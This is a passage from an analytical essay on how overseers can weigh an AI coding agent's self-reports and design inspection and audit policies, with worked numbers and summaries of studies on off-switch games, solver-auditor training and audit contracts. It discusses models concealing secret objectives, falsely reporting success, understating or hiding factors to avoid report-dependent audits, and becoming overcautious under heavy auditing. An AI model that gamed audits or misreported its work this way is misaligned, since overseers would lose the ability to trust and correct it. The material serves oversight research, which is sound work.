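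The injection figures don't transfer directly to faults. An injected word is a foreign pattern, added at a chosen strength while the model is checking for it, whereas a failed step arises from the agent's own work and may not register as unusual. Singh and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would miss a fault that registers as routine. The false reports of success come from real work, but the overseer can check most of them against the log without asking the agent. A self-report would be most useful for a failure that shows up only in the activations, and none of these experiments measured how often an agent reports such a failure.

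## How should an overseer use a report from a system that may be wrong about itself?

The overseer can treat the coding agent's report like any other indicator and weight it by its measured likelihood ratio. Suppose the company asks the agent after every task whether it is sound, and the agent reports a fault in 30% of faulty tasks and 5% of sound ones. These rates are invented, like the others in the example. Suppose also that the agent reports what it believes, so every wrong answer comes from a wrong self-model.

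### What a report adds to the indicator

The agent says it is sound in 70% of faulty tasks and 95% of sound ones, so this answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. After an alarm, the answer lowers the overseer's estimated probability of a fault from 23% to 18%. An inspection is worthwhile when that probability is between 1.9% and 28.8%, so the overseer should still inspect. The expected loss on such a task is 5.1 with an inspection, 8.2 if the overseer stops the agent at once, and 18.3 if the agent continues.

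A report of a fault has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.05, or 6. Where the indicator was silent, it raises the belief from 0.4% to 2.4%, which is just enough to justify an inspection. If the agent's errors are independent of the indicator's, the 10,000 tasks divide as follows:

| Indicator | Agent's report | Faulty | Sound | Belief | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | fault | 18 | 10 | 65% | stop |
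| Alarm | sound | 42 | 188 | 18% | inspect |
| Silence | fault | 12 | 485 | 2.4% | inspect |
| Silence | sound | 28 | 9,217 | 0.3% | continue |

Using the reports this way lowers the loss per task from 0.556 to 0.504, so asking for a report is worthwhile if it costs less than about a twentieth as much as an inspection. It also raises the number of inspections from 258 to 727. Most of the extra inspections are on silent tasks in which the agent reports a fault, and only about one in 41 of those tasks is faulty.

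### The cost of overrating self-knowledge

Suppose the overseer wrongly thinks that only 5% of faulty systems would say they are sound. The answer "sound" then seems to have a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, and the overseer's estimate of the probability of a fault after an alarm falls from 23% to 1.6%. That is below the lower threshold, so the overseer skips the inspection and lets the agent continue. But the true probability of a fault is 18%, and the expected loss on the task is about 18 instead of 5.

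| Policy | Faulty tasks let through | Sound tasks stopped | Inspections | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore reports, inspect after alarms | 52 | 10 | 258 | 0.556 |
| Give reports their true weight | 39 | 44 | 727 | 0.504 |
| Overrate the answer "sound" | 72 | 34 | 497 | 0.808 |

An overseer who trusts the reports too much does worse than one who never asks for them, because too much trust adds a loss of 0.30 per task, while ignoring the reports forgoes a gain of only 0.05.

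The answer "sound" justifies skipping an inspection after an alarm only if fewer than 6% of faulty systems give it. An overseer who is unsure whether the figure is 5% or 70% should skip the inspection only if at least 98.5% sure it is 5%. This is because skipping saves about 45 over 10,000 tasks if the figure is 5%, but loses about 3,000 if it is 70%.

### Random error and constant bias

A constant bias in an agent's reports about itself is much less harmful than random error, provided that the overseer has measured the bias. If the agent's stated probability of a fault is always a fifth of the true one, the overseer can multiply it by five to recover the true probability. No correction will make the stated probabilities useful if they are unrelated to the true ones.

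Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found both kinds of error in reports about behaviour. They asked models to estimate how often they would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the estimates with measured rates in nine evaluations. On average, the models underestimated their rates by 19 percentage points, and the correlation between estimated and measured rates was only 0.04. Adding 19 points to every estimate would remove the average bias but leave the correlation at 0.04, because a constant doesn't change which situations a model rates as riskier.

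Asking a model which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. This partly avoids the bias, because the model doesn't have to state an unflattering figure about itself. But questions about "capable AI agents in general" also did better than direct questions about the model (0.16), so the models may mostly have been drawing on general knowledge of AI assistants. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour far better than its own report did, with a correlation of 0.53.

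These questions are about a model's habits, while the coding agent has to report on a task it has just finished, with the record available to it. The result is still a reason not to trust a report just because it has been corrected for flattery. The bias also varied between evaluations, reaching 42 points in one, so a correction measured on one kind of question may not work for another.

### When the report and the probe read the same thing

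The table of beliefs assumes that the agent's report and the indicator err independently. If the indicator is a probe, both may depend on the same representation inside the model. Martorell and Bianchi found evidence of this in models that rated their own moods. When they altered the activations along a probe's direction, the model's rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood. In the two models where they also tried random directions, only half of the probes had a larger effect than every random direction, so some of the movement may not be specific to the probe.

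Suppose the coding agent internally represents a fault in 70% of faulty tasks and 1% of sound ones. The probe and the report both read this representation, each with its own random mistakes. The mistakes can be such that the overall rates stay exactly as before: 60% and 2% for the probe, 30% and 5% for the report. Someone who tested the two separately would notice nothing unusual, but the beliefs are different:

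| Indicator | Agent's report | Belief if errors are independent | Belief if both read one representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | fault | 65% | 38% |
| Alarm | sound | 18% | 18% |
| Silence | fault | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Silence | sound | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Even an overseer who knew that the representation was present could reach a belief of only 41%, because sound tasks sometimes produce the representation too. Asking again or adding another probe of the same representation can't raise the belief above that.

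At the 1.2% in the third row, a reported fault no longer justifies inspecting a task without an alarm, because the agent tends to miss the same faults as the probe. Reports are then worth using only after an alarm, and the loss per task falls from 0.556 to 0.538 instead of 0.504. As with the inspection, the overseer can find out which column applies by measuring the report's rates separately for tasks with and without an alarm.

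### Measuring a report with planted faults

The most direct way to test an agent's reports is to create both faulty and sound tasks and ask the agent about each. For example, the company could break a tool in half of a set of test tasks, check that the agent conceals the failure, and count its answers. If the agent calls 70 of 100 faulty tasks sound, the 95% interval for the true rate of this error runs from about 60% to 78%. That is precise enough to show that the company should keep inspecting after alarms.

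The overseer would need more evidence to skip inspections. By the reasoning that gave 59 sound cases for a 5% threshold, the agent would have to report at least 49 planted faults in a row before the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of faulty systems report that they are sound.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a design of this kind in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave GPT-4.1 long tasks, some with a secret objective and an instruction to conceal it, and then asked whether it had one. The original model always denied it. After training on 770 short examples of answering factual questions and then honestly saying whether the answers were true, the model nearly always admitted the objective. In control tasks without a secret objective, it falsely admitted to having one 0% to 1% of the time.

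The reported F1 score of 0.98 combines the share of real objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, measured on equal numbers of the two kinds of task. With a false-admission rate of 1%, that score implies that the model admitted about 97% of its objectives. At the coding agent's base rate of 1%, only about half of such admissions would be true. Each task had only 20 control transcripts, and asking about the same transcript ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases. Even if none of the 20 produced a false admission, the actual rate of false admissions could still be almost 14%.

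The experiment tests honesty much more than self-knowledge, because the model could read the secret objective in its instructions. A coding agent that is wrong about itself has no such text to check.

Results on planted faults also may not carry over to natural ones. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests two methods of getting models to report behaviours that additional training has given them. Across seven behaviours and one control with none, the paper's own method had an average hit rate of 0.66 and the other method 0.39. One of the behaviours was inserting French into replies. Changing only the settings of the training that planted it cut the weaker method's coverage from near-perfect to almost none. The averages also include the control, so they mix two rates that the overseer needs separately.

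### Why each version needs its own measurement

The measured rate at which a model admits its failures may not hold after the next round of training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

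Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In one test, the random seed and data stayed the same, and only the way the computer grouped the examples for processing changed, which alters how numbers are rounded. The admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, training was continued ten times from the same half-trained model, and the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Most of the experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but admission rates also varied widely across eight retrainings of a 32-billion-parameter model.

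Suppose sound agents falsely reported a fault 5% of the time. After an alarm, the answer "sound" would lower the overseer's belief that the coding agent is faulty to 19% if the agent's admission rate were 26%, and to 3% if it were 90%. Both figures justify an inspection, so the overseer would inspect after an alarm in either case. But the answer "sound" would be much weaker evidence at the lower admission rate, and a test of coding ability would not reveal the difference.

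Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed puzzles, but this also lowered the share of puzzles the small models solved. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour has a similar difficulty. Blandfort and Pawar found that it can improve the model's predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it acted before the training.

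### Random inspections as measurement

To learn about natural faults, the overseer has to inspect some tasks regardless of what the agent reported. If the overseer inspects only tasks in which the agent reports a fault, the data will omit the 70% of faults that the agent denies, and the agent will appear to admit every fault.

The remedy is to inspect a random share of the tasks in each row of the table and weight the results accordingly. If the overseer inspects one in twenty silent tasks, each fault found there counts as twenty. Studying tasks with an alarm adds few inspections, because most of them need one anyway. Denied faults in silent tasks are much harder to find. There are 28 among 9,245 tasks, so at 80% sensitivity, finding one takes about 410 inspections on average. The overseer will therefore need planted faults as well.

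The inspection's mistakes can badly distort the measurement. If it covered all 9,742 silent tasks, it would flag 32 of the 40 faulty ones and 485 sound ones. An overseer who counted every flag as a fault would conclude that the agent denies about 93% of its faults in these tasks, when the true figure is 70%. Tasks that a random inspection flags therefore need a second, more thorough check before they count as faulty.

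An inspection that helps show whether the report and the probe err independently can be worthwhile even when the task at hand doesn't justify it, as can one that helps estimate the base rate. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the two err independently and a 50% chance that they read the same representation. The expected return from inspecting a silent task with a reported fault is then slightly below the price of the inspection. But over the next 100,000 tasks, inspecting all such cases would save about 2,200 if the errors are independent and lose about 2,400 if they aren't. Knowing which is true before choosing a policy is therefore worth about 1,100.

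About a thousand of these inspections would usually be enough to tell a fault rate of 2.4% from one of 1.2%. The faults they catch would recover nearly all of their price, so the main remaining cost would be the second check on the 65 or so tasks they flag. For a company with only 10,000 tasks ahead of it, knowing which rate applies would be worth only about 110, and the company wouldn't have enough suitable tasks to find out.

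### What a scoring rule can't supply

A company might instead try to get better reports by rewarding accurate ones. Suppose the agent states a probability r that the task is faulty, and the company later learns the truth, x, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The Brier score charges a penalty of (r − x)². If the agent's actual belief is q, it expects a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

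The agent can control only the first term, which is zero when r = q. It therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its belief, and either overstating or understating that belief increases the expected penalty. The second term depends on how much the agent knows.

An agent with no self-knowledge could learn that 1% of its tasks are faulty and report 1% every time. It would be honest and perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.0099, but the overseer would learn nothing about any particular task from its reports. The coding agent, which reports a fault on 30% of faulty tasks and 5% of sound ones, should state 5.7% when it believes there is a fault and 0.7% when it doesn't. Its average penalty would be 0.0098, almost the same. Because the score hardly distinguishes some self-knowledge from none when faults are rare, the overseer should look at the likelihood ratios instead.

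Training a model on a score over many rounds can lead it to make better use of information it already has. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used the Brier score to train its observer, the added role that answers questions about the assistant. Training with this score and multiple-choice questions raised the observer's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering, and its reasoning became almost three times as long. But reports can be scored only when someone can establish whether the state was present.

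### The system's own reasons to accept a check

So far the overseer has decided when to inspect. A system that wants the same outcome as the overseer may have its own reasons to want a check, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out in a simple model. A robot has a plan whose value to a human is u, but it doesn't know u exactly. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide. A human who knows u and chooses rationally allows the plan only if u is positive. The robot's gain from being checked is then

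E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

The first term is the expected value when the human decides, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −10, which matches the coding agent's ratio of S to L. If a system estimates a 20% chance that its plan is bad, its expected value from acting without a check is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it would switch itself off and get 0. With a check, only good plans go ahead, so its expected value is 0.8, and the check is worth 0.8 by its own estimate. If the system instead estimates a 1% chance, its expected value is 0.89 without a check and 0.99 with one, so by its own estimate the check is worth only 0.1.

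An overseer who shared the system's beliefs would value a perfect check as much as the system does. Their valuations diverge when the system's model of itself is wrong. If a system's plans are bad 20% of the time but it puts the figure at 1%, it estimates the benefit of a perfect check at 0.1 when the true benefit is 0.8. The price of an inspection on this scale is also 0.1, so the system has no reason to ask for one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants isn't a good remedy, because it then achieves less for the people it serves.

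Mistakes by the human reduce the gain. Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows a plan of value u. If the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from a check is

σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′ is the slope of π and a correction means that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human tells good plans from bad ones. The second is what the same number of corrections would cost if they came at random.

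The coding agent's inspection misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound tasks. With those error rates, the system that expects 20% of plans to be bad values a check at 0.36, and the one that expects 1% values it at 0.03. A system that is certain of its plan expects to lose 0.05, because it expects a check only to interfere. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version of the problem where the human first signals a preference. If the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

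### Letting a system request its own inspection

A system's request for inspection is a self-report with a practical consequence, and the overseer can weigh it like any other self-report. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system learns when to act and when to ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or step in. This game reduces to the off-switch game if the human always steps in and can only approve or stop the action.

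A request helps only if the overseer responds to it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. The supervisor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Retrieving the item is worth 430 if the shelf is safe and −840 if it isn't, which averages to 49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked, and asking would be worthwhile.

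Tong's robot has perfect information about whether the shelf is safe. Suppose it were instead as unreliable as the coding agent, asking for a check in 30% of hazardous cases and 5% of safe ones. A request would raise the supervisor's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 72%, well above the 34% at which she should step in. The absence of a request would lower it only to 24%. She should therefore act on a request but not take its absence as an assurance that the shelf is safe.

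There are also cases in which a perfectly informed overseer of the system's reasoning would not want it to ask every time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. Running the code is worth:

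| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, because the user can then infer which code it is from whether the assistant asks. But this requires the assistant to be right about the code. If it mistook new-system code for old-system code, it would run it without asking and could crash the user's computer.

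For the coding agent, the overseer should therefore let requests add inspections but not cancel them. If the company dropped the indicator and inspected only on request, it would inspect 525 tasks, let 76 faulty ones through and lose 0.837 per task. It loses 0.556 per task when it inspects after alarms and ignores requests. The agent's self-model misses 70 of the 100 faults, and the agent can't request inspections for faults its self-model has missed.

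An overseer who uses the agent's requests for inspection alongside the indicator can lower the loss to 0.504, provided that the two have independent errors. The agent should weigh the price of an inspection before requesting one, since otherwise an inspection would seem worthwhile on almost every task. But the overseer should not penalize it for asking, because the measured rates would no longer apply if it learned to hide its doubts.

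## What changes when the system adapts to being inspected?

So far we have assumed that the coding agent is faulty on 1% of its tasks, however often the overseer inspects it. That assumption is reasonable for a model that is no longer being trained. But if the developer uses inspection results to train the next version, the fault rate can change with the inspection policy, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the most reward, including faults that nobody caught.

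In 1968, the economist Gary Becker described breaking the law as a rational choice, in which the offender weighs the gain against the risk and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems, but with a narrower meaning of "incentive". In the paper, a system has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. The system doesn't have to know about the inspections or think about rewards.

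### The inspection game

The game has two players, both AI models in training. A solver does a task and either behaves as intended ("aligned") or misbehaves, for example by reporting success after a failed step. An auditor decides whether to check the work, and in the basic version a check always reveals the truth. Five numbers describe the rewards:

- **Catch reward:** what the auditor earns for catching misbehaviour.
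- **False-alarm cost:** what the auditor loses by checking aligned work.
- **Audit cost:** what the auditor pays for every check.
- **Gain from misbehaviour:** the extra reward that misbehaving brings the solver, for instance because graders prefer confident answers.
- **Penalty gap:** how much less the solver earns when an audit catches it than when its work passes.

Training pushes the solver towards good behaviour when the audit rate times the penalty gap exceeds the gain from misbehaviour. It pushes the auditor towards checking when the average check earns more than it costs. Both pushes vanish when

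share of work that is aligned = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

share of work audited = gain from misbehaviour / penalty gap

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching misbehaviour, loses 0.2 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for every check, while the solver gains 0.3 from misbehaving and the penalty gap is 1. The solver is then aligned in 0.9/1.2, or 75%, of cases, and the auditor checks 30%. At these rates, the auditor's average reward for a check is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so training does not push the auditor to change its behaviour.

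The solver's behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the auditor's behaviour only on the solver's. This has a surprising consequence for penalties:

| Change | Aligned | Audited | Misbehaviour that escapes, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Penalty gap doubled | 75% | 15% | 21.3% |
| Gain from misbehaviour halved | 75% | 15% | 21.3% |
| Catch reward doubled | 86% | 30% | 9.5% |
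| Audit cost halved | 79% | 30% | 14.6% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the amount of auditing but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, so more misbehaviour goes undetected. Reducing the temptation has the same effect. To improve the solver's behaviour in this game, the developer has to make auditing more rewarding.

Training may never settle at these rates. If the solver is aligned more than 75% of the time, checking is no longer worthwhile for the auditor, so it checks less. Once it checks less than 30% of the work, the solver benefits from misbehaving again, and as misbehaviour spreads, auditing becomes worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the pair near the point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to check.

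### Training a solver and an auditor together

The test of this proposal used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with seven billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to make it fail or let it pass. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair did on separate problems. A correct program that raised no alarm counted as 1, a caught error as 0.5, declining as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1.

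Over 80 rounds, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Agarwal and colleagues call these wrong programs hallucinations. The best of the main alternatives trained the same pair with fixed rewards and ended at 59.8%. The reported 52% reduction is relative to that figure. Training the solver alone left the rate at 62.2%.

The run with those fixed rewards also showed the weakness the theory predicts. As the solver improved, auditing became less rewarding, and by the middle of training the auditor declined to check 99.7% of the time. The remaining errors then went unnoticed.

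Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the adaptively trained solver submitted wrong programs for 56.75%, compared with 84% for a pair trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, so it had mostly declined problems it would have gotten wrong. However, 85% of its programs failed when it had to attempt every problem, so declining often was a good policy even without much ability to predict which problems it would fail.

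The researchers trained each variant only once, on one small base model. Whether a program works is also unusually clear, because anyone can run the tests. A wrong program isn't necessarily a concealed fault, so the 52% is weak evidence of how much concealment audits would prevent.

### Committing to an audit rate

Penalties fail in the game because the auditor checks only when checking increases its expected reward. An overseer can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate. At just over 30%, training steadily favours good behaviour, and the share of aligned work can rise towards 100%. Nearly every check then finds nothing and incurs a loss of 0.3, so an auditor trained on catch rewards would stop checking. With a committed rate, a heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed without increasing misbehaviour. For example, doubling the penalty gap lowers the required rate to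 just over 15%.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for people who claim benefits or loans. If the penalty rises, the authority can lower its audit rates in proportion and keep the same incentives for less money. Their model also allows a different audit rate for each possible claim. If a false claim k pays pay(k) and costs the claimant pen(k) when an audit exposes it, the audit rate that leaves a liar with an expected payoff of u is

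(pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2, but a false high claim costs the claimant 4 if the authority audits it. Someone entitled only to the low claim gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4a by lying, where a is the audit rate for high claims. These payoffs are equal when a = 1/4. Auditing low claims would be pointless, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

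The authority should keep its audit rate well above the 25% threshold. When an audit costs 1, the authority's payoff is 1.875 just above 25%, where everybody is honest, and 1.85 at 30%. At 24%, everybody claims the high amount and the payoff drops to 0.24. Auditing slightly too much therefore lowers the payoff far less than auditing slightly too little, at least when all claimants respond to the same threshold. A model in training would probably change more gradually.

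### Inspecting according to the report

In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend introduced costly state verification, in which the decision to inspect depends on what the inspected party reports. In its simplest application, a lender can't see how well a borrower's business has done unless it pays for an inspection. The loan contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to have too little money to make it. The lender then takes what it finds, up to the amount due. A borrower who can afford the repayment gains nothing by claiming otherwise, and the lender avoids paying to inspect borrowers who repay.

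This works because the lender inspects the claim that a dishonest borrower would make. For the coding agent, training determines which false report is rewarded. If the developer rewards finished tasks, the agent benefits from falsely reporting that a task is sound. But when there is no alarm, an overseer who follows the earlier table of beliefs inspects a task only if the agent reports a fault. That policy works well when reports are honest, but training under it could teach the agent to stop reporting faults. To keep the reports honest, the overseer also has to inspect some tasks that the agent calls sound.

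### When silence avoids the audit

An experiment on how models explain their own answers shows the same problem in more detail. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question and then ask it to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. These parts, called factors, might be paragraphs of a text or numbers in a sum.

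To audit a factor, the researchers replace it n times and count how often the answer changes. If the true rate of change is t and the model reported r, the expected penalty is

(r − t)² + t(1 − t)/n

The second term is noise from measuring t with only n trials, and it applies even to an honest model. When the audit rates are fixed in advance, the model does best by reporting r = t, as under the Brier score.

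Now suppose the overseer can afford only k audits and directs them to the factors that the model calls important. The model's expected payoff over m factors becomes

U = − Σ k × rⱼ/(r₁ + … + rₘ) × [ (rⱼ − tⱼ)² + tⱼ(1 − tⱼ)/n ]

where the sum runs over the factors j. A factor that the model rates as 0 receives no audit and no penalty. If the model rates every factor as 0, its payoff is 0, the highest possible. Paying the model a bonus for each important factor that an audit covers doesn't solve this, because the model then does better by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

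The proposed remedy is to spread a fixed share of the audits evenly over all factors, whatever the model reports. Suppose there are two factors with true influences of 1 and 0.5, one audit and three replacements. The expected penalties are:

| Report | No fixed share | 10% fixed | 20% fixed | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (1 and 0.5) | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Hide the weaker factor (1 and 0) | 0 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
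| Hide both (0 and 0) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.667 |

A fixed share of 10% is enough to make reporting the truth better than complete silence, but making it better than hiding only the weaker factor takes about 18%. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such cases, because it compares the truth only with complete silence. Even at 20%, reporting the weaker factor as 0.45 instead of 0.5 gives a slightly lower penalty than the truth. A small understatement noticeably reduces the chance of an audit but adds little penalty for the error, because that penalty grows with the square of the error. The exact truth is guaranteed to be best only when none of the audits depend on the report.

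In the researchers' data, fixing 10% of the audits still worked well. They calculated a simulated agent's best reports in 4,000 cases. When the audits depended on the reports, the agent hid 36.9% of the factors. It reported about 98% truthfully with 10% of the audits fixed, and 100% with all of them fixed. Two other scoring rules gave similar results, so the audit policy matters more here than the penalty formula.

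They then gave five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a menu of possible reports, such as the truth, all zeros or all high. When the menu showed the expected reward of each option, the models overwhelmingly chose silence under report-dependent audits and the truth under fixed ones. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, since the researchers had instructed them to pick the option with the highest number. When the models had only a description of the audit policy, they adapted much less. In games with repeated feedback, report-dependent audits led to more hiding, but the researchers treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect. None of the models had been trained on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would adapt with training.

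DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given an account of a job interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics questions and John did well, and was asked who is good at maths. Swapping the genders changed its answer, but it rated gender as having no influence. An audit that used the model's own ratings to choose what to test would not have tested gender.

### Contracts with paid inspection

A company that buys AI work can reward good results instead of penalizing bad ones. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a customer who suspects a provider may secretly run a cheaper model. The customer sees a rough sign of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer evaluation. The contract states in advance which signs lead to that evaluation and what the provider earns for each result.

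In a test with data on OpenAI models, the customer inspected only short answers under the best contract. The contract paid $0.47 for a short answer if human judges preferred it to a reference answer, and $0.03 for any long answer. If a preferred answer is worth $2 to the customer, as the researchers assumed, the customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection. In a test on programming tasks, the best policy depended on the price of inspection. When inspections were cheap, the customer inspected work that had passed all the initial tests. At a higher price, the customer inspected only work that had failed them all, and at a still higher price, the customer inspected nothing.

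The theory gives strange results when the customer may inspect at random. Suppose a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by inspecting, which also costs 1. A customer who always inspects pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, and so gains nothing from a good model.

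If the customer instead inspects with probability q and pays 1/q whenever an inspection finds the good model, the provider still earns 1 on average. The customer now keeps 2 − 1 − q, or 1 − q. At q = 1%, that is 0.99, with a payment of 100 after each successful inspection. At q = 0.01%, it is 0.9999, with a payment of 10,000. Inspection looks almost free, and there is no best contract, because the customer always gains a little more by halving q and doubling the payment. But few customers could afford such large payments, and few providers would accept such a high risk of not being paid.

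Saig and colleagues show that either of two realistic limits restores a best contract:

- **The customer can't commit to inspecting.** Once the work arrives, a customer who would have to pay 1 to inspect it and then 100 to the provider prefers not to look. The provider expects this, so the promise has no effect.
- **An inspection can only reduce the payment.** The provider must then earn at least as much without an inspection as after a good one. At q = 1/2, the provider receives 2 either way and inspections cost another 0.5 on average, which is more than the work is worth.

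In this small example, either limit restores the original result, in which the customer inspects every time and keeps nothing. In other cases, random inspection still helps under these limits, but the saving is no longer unlimited.

The agent in these contracts is a company, not a model. A developer training a model can set rewards as high as they like, since the rewards are only numbers. But rare, large rewards make training slow and erratic. If each task has a 1% chance of inspection (q = 1%), a batch of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no inspections, and the reward varies by about ten times its average. Rare, heavy penalties cause the same problem, so a developer can't replace most inspections just by raising the penalty.

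*Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of this work by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, contrasts inspecting the result of an action with inspecting the action itself, such as which model the provider ran. Looking inside an AI system is closer to inspecting the action, while running the code it writes inspects the result. A contract that pays only for results can't deter a concealed fault that leaves the result unchanged.

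### When the system doesn't know its own state

Most of these models assume that whoever is facing an audit knows the truth. The coding agent often doesn't, because its self-model misses most of its faults. Agarwal and colleagues have a version of their game for a solver whose work turns out differently from what it intended with probability ε, in either direction. The check is also imperfect, with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. Good behaviour then pays only if

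audit rate × (1 − 2ε) × (s − f) × penalty gap > gain from misbehaviour

With a gain of 0.3 and a penalty gap of 1, the required audit rate was 30%. The coding agent's inspection, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, raises it to 40%. If the solver's work also goes against its intention 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), the required rate rises to 50%. If that happens 30% of the time, the overseer would have to audit everything. As ε approaches one half, the penalty barely depends on what the solver intended, and no audit rate is high enough.

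In this version, such mistakes are useful because they give the auditor something to find, so auditing can remain worthwhile even when the solver never intends to misbehave. With ε at 10% and the same inspection, this requires a catch reward above 2.2. The auditor then checks everything and the solver always intends to behave well, which is stable but expensive.

Tax economists have also considered taxpayers who aren't sure what they owe. In a simple model, a taxpayer reports an amount r and pays it if no audit follows. An audit, which happens with probability a, establishes the true amount X and adds a penalty of θ times any shortfall. The taxpayer minimizes the expected payment by choosing r so that

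P(X > r) = (1 − a) / (aθ)

If the penalty is three times the shortfall, a taxpayer who knows the true amount reports it in full once the audit rate exceeds 25%. For a taxpayer who is unsure of the amount, the best report has a 78% chance of being too low at an audit rate of 30%, a 50% chance at 40%, and a one-in-three chance at 50%. Beyond a certain point, more audits therefore make unsure taxpayers too cautious rather than more accurate.

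The coding agent could become overcautious in the same way. Suppose training gives it 1 point for reporting that a task is sound and 0 for reporting a fault, and deducts 100 if an inspection flags a task the agent called sound. An agent with perfect self-knowledge reports honestly at any audit rate between 1.25% and 20%. Above 20%, the expected penalty from false alarms exceeds the 1-point reward, so the agent reports a fault even on sound tasks.

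The agent that recognises 30% of its faults and wrongly suspects a fault in 5% of sound tasks is right only 5.7% of the time when it suspects one. If it reports such a task as sound anyway, an inspection will usually find no fault. The overseer needs an audit rate of at least 10.8% to make the agent report its suspicions, but above 18% the agent reports a fault on every task. The range of audit rates that produces honest reports has shrunk from almost 19 percentage points to about 7, and an overseer who doesn't know how good the agent's self-model is could easily choose a rate outside it.

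Audits that don't depend on the model's report work better when the model adapts to them. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a model that is unsure of a factor's influence scores best by reporting its average estimate, at any fixed audit rate. That report is honest but may be wrong, and the audit can reveal the mistake because it also covers factors that the model considers irrelevant.

In one example of such a mistake, DeepSeek-V4-Flash declined to answer a question about ten paragraphs and named one of them as decisive, but the audit found that changing any of the ten changed its reply. The researchers call this mistaken introspection. Part of this result may be an artefact, though, because they used a different prompt for the altered texts and compared replies by exact wording, so declining in different words would have counted as a change.

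### Random inspection and training

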